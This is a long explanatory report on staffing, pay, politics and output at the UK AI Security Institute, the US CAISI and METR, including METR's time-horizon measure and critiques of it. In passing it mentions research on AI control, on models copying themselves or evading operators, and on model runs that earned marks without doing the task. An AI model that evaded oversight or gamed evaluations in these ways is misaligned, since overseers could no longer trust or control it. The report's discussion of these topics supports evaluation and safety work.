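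Governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and companion programs such as InspectCyber and ControlArena, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Adam Beaumont, who was running the institute when he wrote the review, called these programs the most widely used evaluation tools backed by any government. He gave no number of users, and the comparison is not very demanding because few other governments publish tools of this kind.

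By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released that December and based on two years of results, showed that models were improving rapidly at hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that their safeguards were improving too. The institute's red team has still found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

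Some of the AI Security Institute's research has little to do with testing particular models before release. It published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, of what makes conversational AI persuasive. In 2026 it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with those of closed models. The leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copies of it, so the gap is roughly the time a government has to prepare.

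### How much of this needed people from labs?

Irving joined too late to be credited with some of the institute's early work. The institute had already begun pre-release testing of models when Hogarth announced Irving's appointment on 5 February 2024, and it released Inspect in the month he started work.

Leung was at the institute for both. TIME describes her as leaving OpenAI to become chief technology officer, but the institute's own milestones date that appointment to between February and May 2024, several months after she joined. In a September 2026 farewell notice, the Cabinet Office credited her with a leading role in establishing the institute and helping to build its research capability. Such notices are usually generous, and this one doesn't list the projects she started or ran. She had worked on governance at OpenAI, so she probably contributed more to the institute's direction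 and hiring than to its code.

As part of her work, she travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, called the British institute a template for others.

Other parts of the institute relied on people from universities and government. Oxford professor Chris Summerfield came to lead the research on societal impacts, which includes the persuasion study. The red team's leader, Xander Davies, came from Harvard. Many of the policy and operations staff had worked in the prime minister's office, in national security or at start-ups. They rarely write the papers, but their work matters because a test result has little effect in government if nobody knows which official needs to see it.

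Hogarth used the team's total years of frontier AI experience as his main performance indicator. The total rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. He did not separate years at labs from years at universities, so the total doesn't show how much the institute depended on either.

Well-known lab researchers also made it easier to hire other people. When Hogarth was recruiting in July 2023, one candidate told him that he might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later, Hogarth named Irving, Leung and two Oxford academics in an appeal for applicants. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but the candidate's worry was reasonable, because few ambitious researchers want to be the first to join a government unit that may turn out to have no expertise.

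The work on safety cases and alignment would probably have looked quite different without Irving. The testing programme and Inspect depended less on any one person from a lab. Less prominent engineers from OpenAI or DeepMind may have written important parts of both, but the institute has not published the career histories that would show this.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

Staff below the senior leadership at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Its job advertisements split technical salaries into base pay and a "technical talent allowance", but the institute says this is civil service terminology and the allowance is ordinary pay.

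The New York Times reported that many of the institute's employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but did not say how many or how it had checked the offers. Even those with the smallest of these offers gave up more than nine-tenths of the pay. Some staff called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to spend their whole careers there. A government can do useful work with people who stay for two or three years, but it has to keep replacing them.

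Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest. If he had kept the shares, he could have lost a large sum from a damaging test result on Claude. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. By May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion, about 225 times as much, although his share of the company would have shrunk as it issued new stock. He said that selling was the right decision, though it was expensive and not trivial for someone with a mortgage.

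### Closer to the security services

Technology secretary Peter Kyle explained the institute's change of name to Parliament in February 2025. The new focus was on risks with security implications, but Kyle also wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this possibility.

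Critics thought more than the name had changed. The AI Now Institute, a research group, saw a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. It argued that this was itself a security risk because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

In September 2025 Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the science department had promoted. Transformer wrote that the appointment seemed to cement the institute's focus on national security, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Hersey (2025) called it a step "away from safety" in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*.

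The leadership and partnerships clearly did move towards security, but the claim that safety lost out is harder to support. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after taking its new name and nearly doubled the project's funding by February 2026, with Beaumont in charge. In 2026 its main research areas still included alignment, control and the possibility that a model might copy itself or evade its operators. Biased outputs, which the government had listed among its concerns in 2023, no longer appeared among the examples. People concerned mostly about discrimination by AI systems therefore have a stronger complaint than those worried about losing control of them.

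### The departures of 2026

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving to return to California, though he remains an adviser. His new organisation, Resolution (first called Sequent), is a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of alignment. He founded it with two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and with researchers from Timaeus, another non-profit. More of the alignment team joined later. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, which is more than the institute spends in a year.

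The institute lost its chief scientist and part of the team that ran the Alignment Project. The founders had considered joining a lab but wanted to be free to speak loudly if they found that alignment was harder than the labs hoped. They acknowledged that experienced researchers were scarce and that they might worsen the shortage for others.

Irving did not name a successor in his farewell, but he encouraged experienced research directors who wanted his job to get in touch. That August, the institute named Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Beaumont went back to GCHQ. De Zoete had founded a technology start-up, advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, while Burnikell had spent a decade in government departments. UKTN also reported that the government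 had scrapped the science department under which the institute began, although at the end of November the institute still described itself on its website as part of that department.

Leung gave up her full-time posts a month after those appointments. The institute's two most senior recruits from labs had then both left day-to-day work there within about five months, one to advise and the other to become vice-chair. Nothing suggests that a dispute drove them out, since both gave personal reasons and kept a connection to the institute. But when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors on 29 November 2026, neither man's public biography included a job at a frontier lab.

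Other people who left the institute also went to non-profits. Tom Reed, who had worked on pre-deployment testing, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal, became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. The known exception is Matt Clifford, who built the institute's predecessor and later took a job at Anthropic. These cases can't show that few staff leave for labs, because non-profits tend to announce a new chief executive or host, while labs don't usually announce that they have hired an engineer.

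Stress, as well as pay, might lead staff to leave. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, citing the Financial Times, reported in September 2026 that several of the institute's employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. Sources blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fear of what the models could do. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic. More money would let the institute hire more testers and perhaps ease the schedule, but the labs decide when new models arrive.

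## What became of former lab researchers at the US institute?

Two people who had worked at frontier labs are known to have held senior posts at the US institute. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in April 2024 and stayed after the change of president. Collin Burns came from Anthropic to become its director in April 2026 and held the post for four days.

### Christiano's appointment

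Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, named Christiano to the institute on 16 April 2024. Axios reported that his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models that raised national security concerns. He was well qualified, having helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Labs later used it to turn raw language models into chatbots.

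NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the seven members of the institute's leadership team. Christiano was the only one from a frontier lab. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser at the White House. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a longtime NIST scientist, and the other four came from universities or elsewhere in government.

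In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the most important risks to prevent. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public, so it is hard to tell how widespread the objection was.

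Supporters defended Christiano's objectivity. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that hiring him showed the department was serious about handling AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". The department had given Axios the story exclusively, so this praise is weak evidence of opinion inside NIST.

NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano's beliefs but seem to have cared little about his years at OpenAI. Two years later, the reported problem with Burns was his former employer.

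### What a small team published

The institute never had much money. In April 2024 NIST was asking Congress for $65 million for its main duties under President Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute was only one part of that work. In 2026 the institute's budget was $10 million. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. That autumn and winter, the institute and its British counterpart published two joint evaluations, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The institute also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models. Christiano's remit covered the testing, so he probably had a large part in it, but government reports of this kind rarely show who designed each test.

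The institute also worked on how to run evaluations properly, and in January 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. The guide advises evaluators to start by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Automated benchmarks work best for stable tasks with answers that a program can check, and less well when people must judge the outcome or take part in the task.

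NIST followed it with a paper on statistics in February. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explained the paper's distinction between two kinds of accuracy. If a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalised accuracy is the share it would get right among all questions of the same kind. If the 100 questions are a random sample, that share could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so two models that score 80% and 84% might be equally good. An official deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one needs to know this.

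From 2025, the institute's public evaluations were increasingly about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The change of administration

In January 2025, in his first week back in office, Donald Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had led to the institute's creation, which left its position insecure. Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February and later joined Anthropic, where she runs a team that promotes socially beneficial uses of its models. She had not come to the institute from a lab, so her move was the reverse of the researchers' moves from labs into government.

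That month American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker protection against dismissal. The institute was barely a year old and had many such employees, so a cut across NIST could have removed much of its technical team. The institute survived, but the episode showed that new government units are vulnerable to staff cuts even when their staff are good.

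When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that the standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems for hidden "backdoors" and opposing foreign regulation the administration considered excessive.

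By March 2026 its priorities had moved a long way from those of 2024. A presentation that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee lists five:

- helping AI spread through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure use of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of these is specifically about dangerous abilities in American models, but the centre kept testing for them. Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that early in Trump's term the centre began working informally with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to test models for offensive hacking skills and the ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons.

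Christiano stayed through all this. The OpenAI Foundation credited him in September 2026 with government experience "spanning two administrations".

Much less is known about what happened to the rest of the team. Rob Reich, a senior adviser on leave from Stanford University, returned there. Others have also left the centre, but there is no public list of its technical staff to show how many left or how many went to labs.

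### The four days of Collin Burns

Like Christiano, Burns was a technical researcher. He had led OpenAI's 2023 experiments in which weaker models supervised stronger ones, and the Commerce Department hired him from Anthropic to run the centre.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic had also just built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company allowed only about 40 organisations to use it. The centre's job was to assess models like Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos despite the dispute.

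In one of two accounts of what happened next, Ian Duncan reported in The Washington Post that the White House had pushed Burns out. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and was asked to resign that Thursday afternoon. Officials were worried about his past work at Anthropic. One source added that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection in advance. All the sources were anonymous.

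Mitchell gave the other account in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, on the same Thursday, 23 April. Her sources said the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said, without giving a reason, that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

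These accounts can be reconciled on when Burns started. New employees at a government agency are likely to still be onboarding in their first week, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. The accounts differ over who made the decision, and only the Post's sources explained the decision.

The Post's version is more convincing. The Commerce Department had picked Burns and must have known where he worked, and nothing public about him changed between Monday and Thursday. A late objection from people who had not known about the choice would explain such a quick reversal, whereas "a different direction" does not. The White House's motive is less certain than its intervention, because officials there might also have been annoyed that the department had bypassed them.

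MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Post, later said that the White House removed Burns after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The extracts support only the narrower claims that some senior figures had not heard about his selection and that officials were concerned about his former employer.

A less hostile administration might also have hesitated over Burns, because he would have overseen tests of models built by his recent colleagues and by their competitors. Selling shares removes the financial conflict but not friendships or loyalty. Christiano handles a similar problem by staying out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI, but a director could hardly run a testing centre under those restrictions. Even so, the Post's sources described concern about a company that the administration was fighting, not a conflict-of-interest review that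 Burns failed.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the connection to Anthropic was obviously the reason and called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Burns was in office for four days. Other lab employees considering a government post will have noticed, but it is not known whether anyone has turned one down because of what happened to Burns.

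### Fall's three months

Fall was an experienced science administrator who knew how Washington worked. He directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and before that he was acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He was not known to have worked at a frontier lab, whereas the director he replaced knew from the inside how a lab trains and tests its models.

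Chris Fall resigned in July. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, reported on the 20th that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the centre's acting head. The administration gave no reason for the resignation. An official told Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that people had understood the post to be interim. That would make Fall's three-month stay less surprising, but the Commerce Department had announced him in April as the centre's "next Director" and did not mention that the job was temporary.

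Observers disagreed about how important the centre was by then. Johnson wrote that the White House had raised the centre's standing and treated it as one of the main ways to determine which models were much better at hacking or other tasks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* described it as having little part in some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. In July, for example, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government, and did not name the centre among the participants.

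Both descriptions are probably right, because testing a model is a different job from deciding what to do about the results. When the Commerce Department temporarily restricted Anthropic's newest models that summer, the centre's researchers still played an important part by testing the company's safeguards. The public heard their verdict from Anthropic, which announced that they had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

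### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026, while Fall was director, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, which gave three other parts of the government a central role in testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to create a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

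The centre's mission covers unclassified evaluations, so the order did not end its role. But officials in 2026 worried most about models' ability to hack, and the most sensitive tests of that ability would now happen elsewhere.

A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments until the government had implemented the order. The Standing, an unsigned news tracker and a weak source on its own, also says that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations. Other sources name far fewer public assessments, so the figure may include tests whose results went only to developers or officials.

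The people in charge of AI policy were also changing. David Sacks had left the White House earlier in the year, and Sriram Krishnan, another senior adviser, was about to leave. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Cairncross was holding technical meetings on AI and had clashed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The centre had no permanent advocate in the contest over AI policy, and its director was new and ranked two levels below the commerce secretary.

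Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt. On 26 June Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers build better tests, and he thought the centre's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and did not oppose its new role, but he wanted it to work with the centre.

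There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker do the same. But that doesn't seem to justify withholding everything, because an evaluator can publish an overall score without the method of attack. If the results stay secret, outside researchers also can't find mistakes in the tests, and voters can't tell whether officials ignored a warning.

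### One more evaluation, then none

The halt was partial. On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

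GLM-5.2 seemed to resist malicious instructions better than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) warned that people who run such models on their own computers can still get around the safeguards.

The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, so the centre's staff could still produce a serious evaluation quickly, even in the last weeks of a director's short tenure. Budd had defended this kind of work. His letter may have helped, or officials may never have meant the halt to cover Chinese models.

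If there was an exception for Chinese models, it doesn't seem to have produced anything since. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its powerful Kimi K3 model that same month, but in late November the newest assessment on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the one on GLM-5.2. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

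The rules for the new testing system were secret too. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government completed them on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. The rules were still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

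### The position in December 2026

The centre, now under its third name, still issues guidance. Its October guidance on uninstructed actions by AI agents, written with the NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies are advised to give agents as little access as possible, test their own monitors by attacking them, start or resume training only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and report incidents and near-misses to the centre and the NSA.

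National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance's definition of an incident excludes cases in which an outsider tricks the agent with planted instructions, because the agent is then following someone's orders. Christiano had worked for years on cases in which an agent misbehaves without being tricked this way before he joined the government, but nothing public shows whether he had any part in writing the guidance.

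The centre is also asking for comments, until 22 February 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system's help than without it. NIST lists the draft among its latest AI news. The centre therefore still publishes some research, but it has stopped publishing its own evaluations of particular models. It helped develop the DualChem chemistry benchmark, but Scale AI released those results.

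The centre's leadership was still unsettled in November, when Raman was doing both jobs. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence yet that anyone has changed a finding, but so few results have been published that outsiders would have trouble detecting a change.

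Trump had meanwhile set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, and its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. These overlap heavily with the centre's work, so the recommendations could restore the centre's role or give more of it to the intelligence agencies.

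Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to write the centre into law as a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a president to abolish, but officials weakened the centre in 2026 without abolishing it. They replaced one director within a week, left the post without a permanent holder from July and reportedly stopped staff from publishing their findings. To prevent a repeat, Congress would also have to decide who can dismiss the director and which results the centre must publish.

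## What did they build at independent evaluators?

METR, the non-profit that Beth Barnes started after leaving OpenAI, is the best-known independent evaluator, largely because of a chart that plots AI models by release date and by the length of the tasks they can complete. Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR had about 30 employees at the time.

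### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.

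METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, METR multiplies the times to get eight and takes the cube root, which gives two hours. A fourth person who gave up would not affect the result.

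METR then has the model attempt every task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model earned the marks without really doing the task, and correct the scores. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, one can write the curve as:

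success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, whatever *β* is.

Suppose METR tests a model on 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths. If the model attempts each task six times, there are 60 runs per length.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 80% |
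| 1 hour | 40 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% |

A curve with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 matches all four rows, so the model has a two-hour horizon even though no task in the example takes two hours. The model's 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who needs a model to be reliable.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

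### From one hour to 27

In the original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or just over four months. METR also switched from testing software it had built itself to Inspect, the UK institute's free framework.

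Soon there were few tasks left that the best models failed. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, then wrote harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour.

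These figures cover tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score work. Even so, the "27 hours" figure does not mean that a model can replace a researcher for three days.

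### How far to trust the numbers

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In January, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes (roughly three to 12 hours). For its successor, Opus 4.6, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours with an even wider interval, from five to 66 hours.

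The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. The choice of tasks also matters. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because METR changed the set.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias remains untested, and the analyst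 has asked METR for the data to check it.

Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, pointed out that a computer marks all the answers, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that mistakes have consequences in few of them. METR had disclosed all of this in its original paper. Witkin also thought METR had timed too few people, and that too many of them were peers of its staff. He concluded that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It can't settle that question, but it can show whether one model is better than another at the same software tasks, which is most of what a safety evaluator needs from it.

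Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made a stronger objection because it used data from inside the labs. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

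Some of that gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who already knows the project might work up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four. It is harder to explain why the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam's evidence therefore counts mainly against forecasts that rely on the chart, and less against METR's measurements.

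METR has also been working on measures that avoid some of these problems. In July 2026 it proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve equal improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and only two made real progress. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but the method includes the price of computing and doesn't reduce the result to a pass or a fail.

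### How much of this did former lab staff build?

Barnes is the clearest link between the labs and METR's work. While at OpenAI, she concluded that the field needed an organisation that could judge AI progress independently of the companies. She is a senior author of the 2025 paper. Another author, Daniel Ziegler, had worked on safety at OpenAI. Chris Painter, now METR's president, had worked with Barnes on Irving's debate proposal as a part-time contractor at OpenAI.

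Many of the other authors had no lab background. Kwa had been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and Nikola Jurkovic came straight from his undergraduate degree. David Rein had created GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that every major lab uses, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*.

Tom Cunningham, the former OpenAI economist, is one of 25 technical staff METR names on its website. He, Barnes and Painter are the only current staff known to have worked for a frontier lab, though Painter's work was part-time. Others may have done so without attracting attention. Cunningham is the only person known to have moved directly from a lab to METR in 2024–2025. He left OpenAI in September 2025, six months after METR published the time-horizon paper, so he had no part in creating its best-known measure.

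In the 2026 forum discussion about safety hiring, a critic disputed Barnes's count of only two or three METR employees who had come from full-time technical safety jobs. The critic said about half the people on METR's staff list had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and gave 14 examples.

Barnes went through the 14 names. Some of these people had been making grants or running programmes, and others had been students. She seems to have counted Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan, both from a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and Rein, whom the critic had missed. Adding Barnes would make four. She accepted that Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI at a grant-making foundation, could also count, and was unsure about Kwa. A generous count that included both would be six. Barnes conceded that she had first overstated her claim, but still thought METR had not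 taken much technical talent from the rest of the field.

Both could be right, since someone can spend years in the field without holding a technical research job. The critic had good reason to use the broader definition, because many of these people would probably have worked on another safety project if METR had not existed, whatever their previous job titles. But neither side claimed that METR had depleted the labs' staff. Of the critic's 14 examples, only Barnes and Painter had worked at a lab.

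Some researchers have moved from evaluators to labs. Ziegler and Tao Lin, another of the paper's authors, both appear on Barnes's list of people at Anthropic. The paper's notes already listed Anthropic as an affiliation for work done at METR.

METR's founder brought the idea and some of the expertise from the labs, and a team largely from universities and non-profits used them to develop a measure. An evaluator evidently doesn't need many former lab employees to produce influential research, but it does need access to the labs' models.

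### High pay and too few applicants

Business Insider first reported METR's hiring problem in the summer of 2026. Barnes told the outlet that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

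The exact range was $285,548 to $503,116, according to a March listing on Jobera, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). In 2024 METR had offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. Even the lowest salary in the 2026 listing is about $90,000 above the maximum for most staff at the UK institute.

METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. But its staff receive no company stock, as Painter acknowledged in the Business Insider interview, which 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) retells in Chinese. For a senior researcher at a successful lab, stock can be worth much more than salary, as Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 showed. Painter thought more lab employees might come if governments set clear rules for outside testing, presumably because the work would then be more secure and have more effect.

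Barnes wanted METR to be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage of people already limited how many questions they could study, particularly questions about how models reason internally. He said he would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

METR's finances support Barnes's claim that money is not the main limit. Business Standard reported that METR had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. Even if all 35 employees earned the top advertised salary, that would cover the payroll of about $17.6 million a year for four years. Computing and other costs would shorten that period, but METR could still afford to hire. Part of the staff shortage is METR's own choice, given Barnes's reluctance to pull people away from other good work.

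### Donors, free tokens and friends at the labs

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control. It has never accepted money from an AI company and refuses donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction.

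The ban on donations from lab employees costs a safety organisation a lot of potential funding, because many of those employees are both rich and worried about AI. It also prevents a company's founders from using their personal wealth to pay for an evaluation of their own models.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It does not put a value on them. The labs do not fund METR's payroll, but its day-to-day research is less independent of them, because a lab that stopped supplying free tokens could make that work slower or more expensive.

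Refusing money also does not prevent personal ties. In November 2026 METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a co-author of METR's report on AI research at the company while the work was under way. The co-author turned the offer down. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone in this position must step aside from the project, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). No METR employee owned Anthropic shares at the time.

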